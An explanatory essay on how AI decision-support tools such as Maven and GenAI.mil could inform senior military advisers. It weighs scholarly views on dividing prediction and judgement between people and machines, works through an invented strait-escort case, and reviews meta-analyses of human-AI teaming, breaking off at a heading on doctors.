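# Using AI to inform expert military advisers on strategic decisions

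## What military advisers contribute to strategic decisions, and where AI now enters

When a government considers using military force, political leaders make the decision and answer for the result, and senior officers advise them. The officers know what their own forces can do and have spent their careers studying how an opponent might respond. Artificial intelligence (AI) has started to enter this process at the lower levels, where software now sorts intelligence, drafts staff papers and ranks military options. Officials in Washington want it used in every kind of military decision. An adviser who draws on such software might overlook less, but might also lend a senior officer's authority to its mistakes.

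### The adviser's job

An expert military adviser is a senior officer, or an expert on that officer's staff, who gives political leaders professional advice but does not make the decisions. When leaders are considering the use of force, the advice covers what the adversary can do and intends to do, what options the government has, and what each option would probably lead to.

The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff is a convenient example of a military adviser because federal law defines the job. The U.S. Code's section *Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2024) makes him the principal military adviser to the President, the Secretary of Defense, the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. The U.S. Code's section *Chairman* ranks him above every other American officer but forbids him to command any of them. He prepares "military analysis, options, and plans" to recommend to the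 President and the Secretary. He also compares the forces of the United States and its allies with those of potential adversaries, an exercise known as net assessment. Every year he assesses the risks in the national military strategy, and the law leaves him to judge what counts as a "significant" risk.

Net assessment deals with capabilities, such as ships, missiles and days of fuel, which a staff can count or at least estimate. The law covers an adversary's intentions only under the chairman's general duty to assess threats, although in a crisis they are often what a president most wants to know and what his advisers know least about. The law is more explicit about disagreement. If another member of the Joint Chiefs gives the chairman a dissenting opinion, the chairman must present it at the same time as his own. Congress evidently expected that competent officers looking at the same intelligence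 would sometimes reach different conclusions.

### What makes a judgement strategic

Military writers usually separate three levels of decision. Tactical decisions concern a single engagement, such as which aircraft should hit which radar. Operational decisions arrange forces, movements and supplies into a campaign. Strategic decisions concern whether, when and to what political end to use or threaten force, and the people making them have incomplete information and few comparable cases. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, similarly distinguish AI on the battlefield from AI in the "war-room". They point out that international humanitarian law governs how a war is fought, while the United Nations Charter restricts the decision to start one.

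The first difficulty in using AI for strategic decisions is the shortage of comparable cases. American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Many of those targeting choices must have been alike in the ways that matter, which suits machine learning because it finds patterns across many examples. But the decision to go to war with Iran happened only once, and the earlier wars an adviser might compare it with differ in their weapons, alliances and leaders. Nobody can say in advance which of those differences will matter.

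Feedback on strategic decisions is also slow or never comes, which leaves advisers and AI models little to learn from. By contrast, a drone camera usually shows within minutes whether a missile hit a building. In October 1962 the Joint Chiefs urged President Kennedy to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba and invade the island. He chose a naval blockade and the Soviets removed their missiles, so no one will ever see what the air strikes would have led to. American officials learned only some thirty years later that the Soviet troops in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons, which made invading look riskier than it had in 1962.

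The people making a strategic decision may also disagree about its aims. Everyone in a targeting cell wants to destroy the target, spare civilians and bring the aircraft home, but ministers discussing the same war may want to deter the adversary, punish it, reassure an ally or bring down a government. An option that serves one of these aims can wreck another. Ministers may also prefer to leave the aim vague.

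A 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base shows how much easier it is to judge advice when these difficulties are absent. According to War on the Rocks, an American defence commentary outlet, an AI system produced courses of action (worked-out options for reaching a military objective) in less than a minute, with a viability rating of 97 per cent. Human planners took about 19 minutes and scored 48 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate the system's advantage, because the trial lasted two weeks and the vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution", and experienced planners still had to catch hidden assumptions that made some options unworkable. The plans could be scored at all because "viable" meant that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. A competent planner can check that before anyone takes off, whereas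 no comparable check existed for the advice to invade Cuba.

The levels overlap. A strike on one bunker can change a war if the head of state is inside, and plenty of strategic advice depends on work that looks operational, such as estimating how long a stock of missiles will last.

### What the software supplies

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a decision-maker information, predictions, options or recommendations. These four kinds of output leave different amounts of judgement to the decision-maker. Many recent systems contain a large language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language.

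- **Information** describes what is there. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform, finds possible targets in satellite and drone imagery and puts a yellow box around them on the user's screen, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains (CSIS is a Washington think tank).
- **Prediction** estimates what will happen. Erskine and Miller cite reports that a consultancy, Rhombus Power, and contractors working with US special forces have tested machine learning as a way to anticipate an adversary's attacks.
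- **Options** are things the decider could do. The courses of action at Nellis belong here.
- **Recommendation** ranks the options or picks one. Maven contains an algorithm that proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets available for a given strike, according to CSIS.

In practice, the categories of output overlap. A list of three options is partly a recommendation, because a busy adviser will seldom look for a fourth. Making a prediction about only one option has much the same effect. Unlike the other outputs, a recommendation also requires a goal. For a strike, a programmer can specify the goal in terms of time, distance and fuel. For a decision about war, somebody must first settle the contested aims, or the software will rank the options by an aim that no minister chose.

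### How to describe a person and a machine working together

In human-machine teaming, a person and an AI system each contribute to one task. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, used the phrase in October 2026 for his command's AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that human staff check the agents' work every day. "Teaming" here refers to how the work is divided, not how well it is done, and a team can perform worse than one of its members.

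AI augments a person who does better with it than without it. Synergy requires the person with AI to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an intelligence officer looks at a hundred past troop build-ups and judges which of them came before an attack. She gets 60 right alone and 68 with an AI system's help, but the AI system alone gets 75. This is augmentation without synergy, and a minister who cared only about accuracy would have done better to use the AI system's answers alone. People who say that AI "helps" experts often mean augmentation but let listeners assume they mean synergy.

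The officer can misjudge cases by trusting the system too much. For example, it classifies one build-up as a routine exercise, and she accepts this despite a report of field hospitals and blood supplies moving to the border. This is automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong and there was reason to reject it. Erskine and Miller use the term more broadly, for the human tendency to trust and follow whatever a computer produces. The narrower definition is more useful for experiments because researchers can count the instances and because it excludes accepting good advice, which is not an error.

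An adviser can also make mistakes by trusting the AI system too little. If it correctly warns of an attack and shows her sound evidence, but she dismisses the warning because the system embarrassed her last month over something unrelated, she is showing algorithm aversion. The term means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right and there was reason to follow it. Telling advisers to be sceptical of the software may well make them less likely to trust it too much but more likely to trust it too little, so a fair test has to count both errors.

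Calibration is the match between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecasts prove true. If an officer gives each of fifty events a 70 per cent chance, about 35 of them should happen. If only 20 do, she is overconfident, however good her reasoning sounded each time. The same test applies to an AI system. But the test needs dozens of forecasts with known outcomes, and a chairman of the Joint Chiefs may advise on only a handful of decisions to go to war during his term.

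### What the Pentagon uses in late 2026

Changes to official names make the American documents confusing to read. The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, and it now tells officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new term covers the same technologies, and the office's programmes carry on as before.

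The **Maven Smart System**, built by Palantir, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to relieve analysts who were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video. The system combines many streams of intelligence on one map and lets a user pick a target, compare ways to strike it, order the strike and watch the result. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. About 50,000 people used the system in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted by Harper. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

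Maven also has a language-model layer, which comes closer to an adviser's work. A former chief technology officer of the programme has said that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. Until 2026 the layer used Anthropic's Claude. After a dispute over contract terms, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and CSIS could not establish which model would replace it. An adviser who had learned what errors one model tends to make would have to learn this again for its replacement.

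Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). He described the system as a "single-pane-of-glass" for everyone from the operator in the field to the chairman and the President.

**GenAI.mil** is a web portal that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial language models. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025), and added ChatGPT Mil and a version of xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. By then, MeriTalk reports, more than 1.7 million people had used it, out of a workforce of over three million. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article from the Pentagon's news service,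 describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning, policy, logistics and administration. Advice on using force depends on secret intelligence and war plans, which officers may not put into ChatGPT Mil. That restriction applies only to this portal, and the Department of War has also arranged for eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to deploy their technology on its classified networks.

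**Agent Network**, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, is the newest of the three. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department says the network does not select or strike targets on its own. The network serves the commanders of regional commands, and its stated uses are battle management, decision support and targeting.

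### How far any of this reaches strategic advice

The documented uses are mostly operational, along with a large amount of office work. There is little public evidence that AI informs advice on whether to use force. Stanley's remark about the President and the chairman comes closest in these official statements, but he describes a shared display and does not claim that the software advised anyone on going to war. His figures, like those in the press releases, come from the people who run the programmes, and they measure speed and volume rather than whether anyone's judgement improved.

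Erskine and Miller call AI's direct contribution to decisions on the resort to force "imminent and inevitable", but they still treat it as a future development. They describe AI as already contributing indirectly, through the collection and analysis of intelligence. As a sign of where things are heading, they cite companies' promises, such as Scale AI's pitch of its Defense Llama model to "strategic planners". Such pitches suggest what a company hopes to sell, but they are poor evidence of how a general staff uses the product.

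Strategic advisers may be using AI without public evidence of it, because their deliberations are secret. The Joint Staff, which works for the chairman, already uses Maven, and at least one officer there has probably asked a language model to help with a briefing. Outsiders may find it harder to tell from now on. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts have urged the renamed office to give the public the kind of information its predecessor used to supply.

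For now, AI is more likely to enter military advice through the parts that can be counted than through the commander's own judgement, though scholars have proposed ways for it to support that too. Stanley has said that the Iran war exposed the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks, and Maven is now taking in data on readiness, supply chains and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). A chairman who uses a figure from Maven to tell the President how many weeks the interceptors will last is already giving strategic advice informed by AI. He still has to judge, alone or with his staff, whether the adversary would give in before the interceptors run out.

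## Deciding which parts of the advice to give to a machine

When the chairman takes a missile count from Maven and judges the adversary's will himself, he divides his advice between a machine and a person. Few people would object to that division, but it is harder to say who should do the work in between, such as listing the options or estimating how an adversary would react to each one. Scholars and officers have proposed several ways to divide this work. James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, doubts that any division will hold under the pressures of a real conflict.

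### Machines predict, people judge

The best-known proposal comes from the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that machine learning makes statistical prediction easier to produce and so raises the value of its complements, which are good data and clear judgement. (A complement is something people want more of when something else becomes easier to get, as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper.) They expect armies that rely on AI to need human judgement more than before.

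*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, so it includes recognising a missile launcher in a blurred photograph as well as forecasting next week's fighting. Judgement means deciding what to value and how much.

The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, the two scholars' own short version of the argument, illustrates this with an umbrella. A machine can forecast rain, but only a person can say whether staying dry is worth the bother of carrying one. Some invented numbers make the point exact. The forecast gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, and carrying the umbrella costs 2 units of bother. Someone in a new suit, for whom getting wet costs 10, should take it, because 0.3 × 10 = 3. Someone in old clothes, for whom getting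 wet costs 5, should leave it at home, because 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. They have the same forecast and should do opposite things. Decision theory scores any action *a* in the same way:

$$V(a) = \sum_s p(s \mid a)\,u(a,s)$$

Here *s* is a possible outcome, *p* is its probability if one takes the action, and *u* is how good or bad it would be. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's division of labor, the machine supplies *p* and the person supplies *u*.

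If people can fix *u* in advance for every case, the machine can act without them. For example, some medical diagnoses lead straight to one treatment, but the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies with the patient, so a doctor has to decide each time. The 2020 paper therefore sorts military work by whether there is plenty of data and whether the judgement is easy to define. Logistics and administration meet both conditions and suit automation. People keep the advantage in strategy and command, which meet neither. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but difficult judgements, so the paper assigns them to human-machine teams. The dangerous combination is a clear goal with poor data, because a machine will pursue the goal regardless and may hit the wrong target.

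In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) repeated the argument after ChatGPT appeared. He writes that commercial AI developed among law-abiding firms that had many opportunities to train their systems, whereas war is rare and lacks that order.

The scheme is less clear about the other side's resolve, which matters most in a crisis. The National Interest article lists the aims, resolve and risk tolerance of Vladimir Putin, Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Joe Biden among matters that "are not really about prediction at all". That is true of Biden's resolve when Biden is the one deciding. But an American adviser doesn't know Putin's resolve, and under the two scholars' own definition, filling in that missing information is prediction, with hardly any data to base it on. Calling it "judgement" assigns the task to a person without showing that the person can do it well.

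### Other ways to divide the work

The philosopher Karina Vold asks how AI could sharpen a commander's intuition. One way is to help narrow down the courses of action. A US Army planning handbook allows a commander who is desperately short of time to have the staff develop only one, often chosen by intuition. Vold imagines software that compares many more against the terrain, weather, nearby civilians and the state of both sides' forces. The commander would treat its ranking as one more piece of evidence. Software could also draw diagrams and project how a manoeuvre might unfold, which would support the commander's mental model, the simplified picture of a situation that a person reasons with. A smart watch could warn commanders when they are too tired to think clearly, which people are bad at noticing in themselves. Vold's earlier article, *Human-AI Cognitive Teaming*, suggests that AI could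 also support memory and "mind-modelling", or working out what somebody else is thinking.

Vold presents these as possible benefits and does not claim that they outweigh the risks. The data she expects the software to use, such as elevation maps and the army's own inventories, would help more with planning a campaign than with deciding whether to start one. The case for monitoring fatigue is stronger, because a wearable device collects new data on the wearer's pulse and sleep every day. Those data would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

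*The Machine Staff*, a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, proposes that AI do most of the collecting, combining and updating of information for military staffs. Headquarters would then cut mainly the posts that produce information and keep the experienced officers who can challenge it. The main example is the running estimate, the assessment that each staff section keeps up to date for the commander. The US Army has found that commanders often leave briefings without the knowledge they need because the staff showed them raw data instead of conclusions. The article recommends that the Pentagon try the change in one headquarters first. Its argument concerns field headquarters, which have to be small and mobile to escape drones, and a chief of defence in the capital has less reason to shrink his staff. He has good reason to keep the people who can find flaws in an estimate, but many of them learned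 to do so by writing estimates themselves, work that AI would largely take over.

According to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, a summary of their 2024 article, Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler think AI can offer an unemotional view in a nuclear crisis, improve the analysis of data and help decipher motives. They would keep people in charge, because a machine cannot feel the fear or trust that influences human decisions. AI would therefore help interpret the adversary, a task Goldfarb and Lindsay leave to people. It might suggest other explanations to an exhausted adviser who has fixed on one reason why the other side moved its missiles.

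Others have reached similar positions. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate, but warns against reducing human involvement in launch decisions. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, expects AI to influence nuclear strategy mainly by changing how people think about escalation and bargaining. If so, requiring a human to give the launch order does little to limit that influence. All of these are arguments about what AI could do for an adviser, and none is based on a trial with real advisers in a crisis.

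### Johnson's objection

Johnson argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) that AI cannot "effectively, reliably, or safely complement" people in understanding the strategic environment, let alone replace them. OODA stands for observe, orient, decide, act, the four steps in a model of decision-making by John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and theorist. Officers mostly quote the model as advice to complete the loop faster than the enemy. Johnson thinks they neglect orientation, the step in which people make sense of what they see by drawing on their culture, their experience and whatever is new in the situation. Goldfarb and Lindsay match this step with prediction and expect machines to do more of it. In Johnson's view, orientation also determines what a person notices, so nobody can detach it and give it to software.

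He has several reasons for thinking that software would do it badly.

- **Data.** Nuclear war offers no record to learn from, so a system would have to train on simulations. Even when a new crisis resembles an old one, chance plays too large a part for statistics to be a precise guide.
- **Reasoning.** Machine learning works by induction, which extends patterns from past examples. A person facing something new can use abduction, which means looking for the explanation that would best account for the odd facts. People can also reflect on their own thinking.
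- **The enemy.** Johnson follows the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who wrote that war directs the will at a living object that reacts. Adversaries break the rules or invent new ones, while an algorithm trained on fixed data keeps playing the old game.
- **Values.** No algorithm can encode everything people care about, including mercy and courage. Nor can it say which interests are worth soldiers' lives or when a state should sue for peace.

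Johnson expects the boundary between prediction and judgment to blur under the remedy that Goldfarb and Lindsay's work suggests, letting machines predict and people judge. This is because stressed officers defer to the machine, officials bend intelligence to suit their policy, and fear of a faster rival discourages everyone from stopping to check. Confining AI to tactical decisions would not contain the problem either, because those decisions have strategic effects. In an earlier article, Johnson concluded that decision-support tools that replace human empathy, creativity and intuition would be "fundamentally destabilizing".

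Johnson published the 2022 article four months before ChatGPT came out, and his examples of what AI did well were systems for playing StarCraft and flying simulated dogfights. Some of his premises are now dated. He describes algorithms as static and cut off from the world, but a language model can now process this morning's diplomatic cables, and the Pentagon says its Agent Network scans intelligence continuously. The model's training still ends at some date, so it interprets new cables using patterns learned before then. The contrast between induction and abduction has also weakened. If an officer tells a current language model that field hospitals have moved to a border, it will list several explanations and the further evidence that would distinguish them. Whether or not this is really abduction, the officer can use it as if it were. The model may still rank the explanations badly, and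 War on the Rocks warns that increasingly coherent writing can hide a weak assumption.

His point about values needs restating, because "unable to encode" is now too strong. A language model can apply a priority that ministers have set, such as sparing civilians before saving ships, to a case nobody foresaw. But the model has no authority to set the priority. Voters cannot remove it from office, and it would not lose family members in a war.

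The shortage of data remains. A language model may have been trained on a thousand books about the Cuban missile crisis, but they all describe one crisis. Adversaries also remain a problem. Goldfarb and Lindsay agree with Johnson that if AI becomes good at predicting the answer to a problem, a clever adversary will change the problem. The adversary can also feed the AI decoys.

These surviving premises make a strong case against trusting a machine's forecast of how a war will go. The case against AI as a complement is weaker, because an adviser can use a list of rival explanations without trusting the machine to choose among them. Johnson grants that AI could reduce the work of processing data and find unexpected patterns. His premise about data also applies to people. He says machines lack the intuition that comes from experience, but serving generals have no experience of fighting a nuclear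 war either.

### When an officer's judgement deserves weight

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for cataloguing errors in intuitive judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds. In a joint 2009 article, they agreed that skilled intuition requires a situation with regular patterns and enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. They warned that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

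The same person can meet the conditions in one job and fail them in a later one. A naval officer who captains a frigate has watched hundreds of small boats approach and learned within minutes which were fishing and which were testing her, so her sense that one is behaving oddly deserves a good deal of weight. Twenty years later, as chief of defence, she tells the prime minister that a foreign government will back down. She may never have made such a forecast before, and may never learn why the government did what it did. She feels equally sure of both judgments, but her higher rank makes the second sound more reliable.

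Machine learning needs much the same conditions as an officer's intuition, so where the intuition is least reliable, a machine's forecast is often unreliable too. The weakness of one is therefore no reason to give the task to the other. Kahneman and Klein identified an exception where the patterns are weak but real. A simple formula can then beat an expert because it applies the same cues more consistently. If historians can count how often states have fired on escorted ships, that frequency is useful, even though it will not settle the current case. Otherwise, the choice between officer and machine may depend on which has information the other lacks. The chief of defence may have negotiated with the foreign navy's commander, or read a spy's report that the rules forbid her to enter into the system.

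Commanders put great faith in professional judgement. Sjøgren (2022), in *What Military Commanders do and how they do it*, argues from 30 interviews with current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers that commanders use it to make the key decisions in planning. They value formal planning procedures but also see a need for surprise, creativity and risk. The interviews show how commanders understand their job, but not whether their decisions were good, because nobody compared those decisions with what another person or a machine would have chosen.

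Sjøgren's account of the staff is more useful for dividing the work between people and machines. He writes that a military staff left to itself becomes mechanical and pursues control and optimisation, and that the commander has to stop it from settling for a predictable textbook solution. In *Entering the war machine*, Sjøgren (2025) found something similar in a multinational NATO headquarters, where the work centred more on processing, or "feeding the beast", than on creative thinking. Software trained on doctrine could well do this processing faster. A commander with no special skill at forecasting might therefore still be useful for rejecting plans that the enemy would expect.

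According to War Room (2025), the online journal of the Army War College, US Army doctrine has wavered for a century between a fast estimate that is based on the commander's intuition and a slower one that the staff works out together.

### Whether prediction and judgement come apart

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways question the assumption made so far that a government can tell which work is prediction and which is judgement. They write that AI decision-support systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In their illustration, software combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it, which the software also produces. A commander then approves the strike, making the formal decision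 but choosing only among possibilities that software selected and described.

Before anyone can fill in *p* or *u* in the formula for scoring actions, somebody has to write down which actions *a* to compare and which outcomes *s* to consider. An action missing from the list gets no score. If the outcomes leave out a split with an ally, every option that would split the alliance looks better than it is, and more accurate probabilities won't correct that.

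E-International Relations (2022) had published a more general version of the objection. Changing the process that leads to a decision changes the decision itself, so a government that concentrates on the final choice will miss what changed earlier. RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, by Peter Layton, suggests that because AI favours what people can measure, it will tend to favour attrition, which one can count in tanks and men, over manoeuvres meant to break an enemy's will. Layton points to Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas. Foot soldiers were easier to find than senior commanders, and they came to dominate the lists of targets. He also wonders whether similar software encouraged the static fighting in Ukraine in 2023, but admits that nobody could prove it.

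The best reply is that Goldfarb and Lindsay never confined judgement to the last step. In The National Interest they say that judgement "determines what to predict" as well as what to do with the prediction. On that view, a staff that lets software choose the options has handed over some of the judgement. The memo therefore describes a bad division of the work but does not show that a better one is impossible.

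Human staffs also shape decisions before they reach the leader. In October 1962, Kennedy's advisers spent much of their first day on versions of an air strike, and the blockade gained support only over the following days. Presidents keep their staffs despite this, but ask what they have left out and send them back for more options. An adviser can treat software similarly by writing down the aims, the questions and a first list of options before opening it. The software may then add to the list but not delete from it, and it must keep a record of what it ranked low.

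This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. The record will contain only options that the software generated, so it cannot reveal a gap in the training data. A tired adviser may skip the written list. Layton's worry also remains, because a machine can estimate fuel precisely but an ally's patience only vaguely, and people in a briefing tend to give the precise figure more weight. Still, Rosen and Anderson-Samways write mainly about targeting, where an officer may face a long list and have very little time. A cabinet considering war usually has a handful of options and at least a few hours, so it has time to ask who drew up the list.

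### A worked case: escorting ships through a strait

Suppose a country on a busy strait has seized two foreign tankers in a month, claiming they broke its pollution rules. (The case and its figures are invented.) Shipowners in another country want naval protection. Their prime minister asks the chief of defence whether the navy should escort merchant ships through the strait, and wants an answer in two days.

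The chief can divide the advice into eight tasks and put four questions to each.

- **Past data.** Are there many comparable cases with known outcomes?
- **Checkable output.** Can a competent person tell whether the answer is right before anyone acts on it?
- **Private information.** Does the adviser know something relevant that the machine does not?
- **Dependence on values.** Could two people agree on all the facts and still give different answers?

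The first question is whether the task requires a judgment about values. If it does, a person should be responsible for it, and the machine can at most work out what follows from each choice. Otherwise, plentiful data and a checkable answer are reasons to use the machine, while private information is a reason to involve the adviser.

| Task | Past data | Checkable output | Private information | Dependence on values | Who does it |
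|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out how many escorts the navy can sustain | Plenty | Yes | Some | Low | Machine, after the adviser corrects the inputs |
| Track shipping and flag unusual moves by the coastal state's boats | Plenty | Mostly | Little | Low | Machine |
| Estimate what its boats, mines and missiles could do to a convoy | Some | Partly | Much | Low | Both |
| Judge whether its leaders would fire on an escorted ship | Very little | No | Much | Low | Adviser, using the machine for rival explanations |
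| List the options | Little | Partly | Some | High | Both, with the adviser going first |
| Trace what each option would lead to | Mixed | Partly | Some | Medium | Both |
| Draft the rules on when a captain may fire | Some | Partly | Some | High | Adviser and lawyers, using the machine to find gaps |
| Recommend whether the aim is worth the risk | None | No | Some | High | Adviser |

Working out how many escorts are needed looks like the easiest task. Twelve of the country's merchant ships use the strait each week, which makes three convoys of four. Each convoy needs two frigates for three days, including refuelling, so one pair of frigates can escort two convoys a week, and three convoys need two pairs, or four frigates. The navy owns nine frigates but can keep only a third of them, or three, on station, because the rest are training or under repair. Three frigates are enough for one pair,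 which can protect eight of the twelve ships. Software can produce this answer immediately, and a staff officer can check it by hand.

Even here the chief can add something, because one of the captains has told her privately that his gearbox will not last the month, so the spare frigate may soon be needed for the pair. The figure of twelve also depends on a choice about values, since it counts only ships that fly the national flag. If the navy should also protect ships that citizens own under foreign flags, or any ship that carries the country's fuel, the number might be thirty. Ministers have to say which ships they want to protect before the software can count them.

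Whether the coastal state would open fire matters more than any of this, and neither the chief nor the machine is well placed to know. The machine can translate the state's announcements, compare them with earlier ones and suggest why it seized the tankers. Perhaps the leaders wanted something to bargain with, or a local commander acted without orders, or they hoped to lure a warship into an incident. Each explanation gives the intelligence staff something different to look for. If a local commander acted alone, for example, the capital probably took a while to produce its story about pollution. The chief adds the spy's report and her own memory of the foreign admiral. She has never had regular patterns or prompt feedback to learn from when making this kind of forecast, so she should give the prime minister her reasons and a wide range of probabilities rather than ask him to trust her instinct.

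Rosen and Anderson-Samways's warning applies most directly to the list of options. The prime minister asked whether to escort the convoys, and software given the question in his own words may return six excellent escort plans. Before opening the software, the chief writes down alternatives, such as following the convoys at a distance, asking a neutral neighbour to escort them, or sending the most important cargo overland while diplomats negotiate. The software then suggests something nobody on the staff had thought of, which is to put independent pollution inspectors on the ships and so deprive the coastal state of its excuse. A rule that barred the software from anything involving values would have prevented this suggestion.

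The work of writing rules on opening fire divides between people and AI in a similar way. Goldfarb and Lindsay class such rules as matters of political preference and moral value, where AI is of little help. AI should certainly not decide how much danger a crew must accept before shooting at what may be a fishing boat. But it can run the lawyers' draft through a few hundred imagined encounters and find the ones in which one rule requires the captain to fire and another forbids it. A person can check each conflict by reading the two rules. The chief and the ministers must then choose which rule takes precedence.

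The right assignments will soon change. If the government does send escorts, after twenty convoys it will have a record of how the coastal state's boats behave around warships, and the machine's forecasts of harassment may become worth using. But the coastal state will also be watching the convoys. If it starts laying mines at night, the record of how its boats behave by day will be of little use, and the chief will have to ask the four questions about each task again.

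## What medicine, forecasting and business show about experts who use AI advice

No published trial has tested real chiefs of defence with and without AI in a crisis, so the chief of defence in the strait example had to reason her way through each task. Researchers have tested doctors, forecasters, consultants and other people whose answers are easier to mark. AI usually helps these experts, but they much less often improve on what the AI would have done alone. Whether they do seems to depend on conditions that strategic advice only partly meets.

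### What hundreds of experiments add up to

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers in a meta-analysis of people working with generative AI (systems that produce text or images). AI agents do most of the searching and reading, so the analysis can include new papers as they appear. In the October 2026 run, people with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of g = 0.53. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those experiments, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

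The letter g stands for Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in units of the ordinary spread between individuals:

$$g = J \cdot \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

Here the two *x̄* terms are the groups' average scores, *s* is the standard deviation within the groups, and *J* is a correction that matters only in small experiments. Suppose officers working alone average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. A g of 0.53 would mean that officers with AI average 65.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average officer with AI would beat about 70 per cent of the officers without it. A g of −0.35 would mean that officers with AI score 3.5 points lower on average than either the officers alone or the AI alone, whichever does better.

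So the typical result is augmentation without synergy, as with the invented intelligence officer and her troop build-ups.

Combining the two figures would not give a reliable estimate of how far AI is ahead. The first comes from 451 experiments and the second from 54, and researchers who test the AI alone may choose tasks that suit it. The second comparison is also slightly biased against the team, because the team has to beat whichever party scored higher alone, and in a small experiment that score is often partly luck. When Vaccaro and colleagues dropped the outlying experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20.

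Results vary widely around the averages. A statistic called I² estimates the share of variation between results that goes beyond what chance in sampling would produce, and it is about 93 per cent for both comparisons. The experiments differ, as one would expect when some concern programming and others essays or diagnosis, so an average over all of them predicts little about a particular headquarters. There are also signs that small experiments reported larger benefits from AI, which often happens when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished. The agents that extracted the numbers can also misread a paper, and the researchers themselves checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

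*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier meta-analysis by the same three people, covered 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. It found a similar average loss (g = −0.23), but results differed according to whether the people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

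One team of experimenters tested both situations with the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in each. People asked to identify birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People asked to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The difference probably also arises because someone working with a much stronger AI has few of its errors to correct and many opportunities to add her own.

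In more than 95 per cent of these older experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI had each worked out a complete answer. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, and these showed a small gain that could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, which has more such experiments, dividing the work was associated with more augmentation and more synergy. This gives only a little support to the task-by-task approach in the strait example, because the authors call these comparisons exploratory and did not correct for having run many of them. The evidence on explanations is weaker still. People gained more from an AI that explained its answers in the 2026 analysis, but explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 one.

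The type of task also mattered in the 2024 results. Combinations did worse when people had to choose from a fixed set of answers (g = −0.27) and somewhat better when they had to create something (0.19, though this too could be chance). A military adviser does both. Thinking up ways to protect shipping is a creative task, while judging whether the other side will shoot means choosing between a few answers.

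### Doctors with a language model

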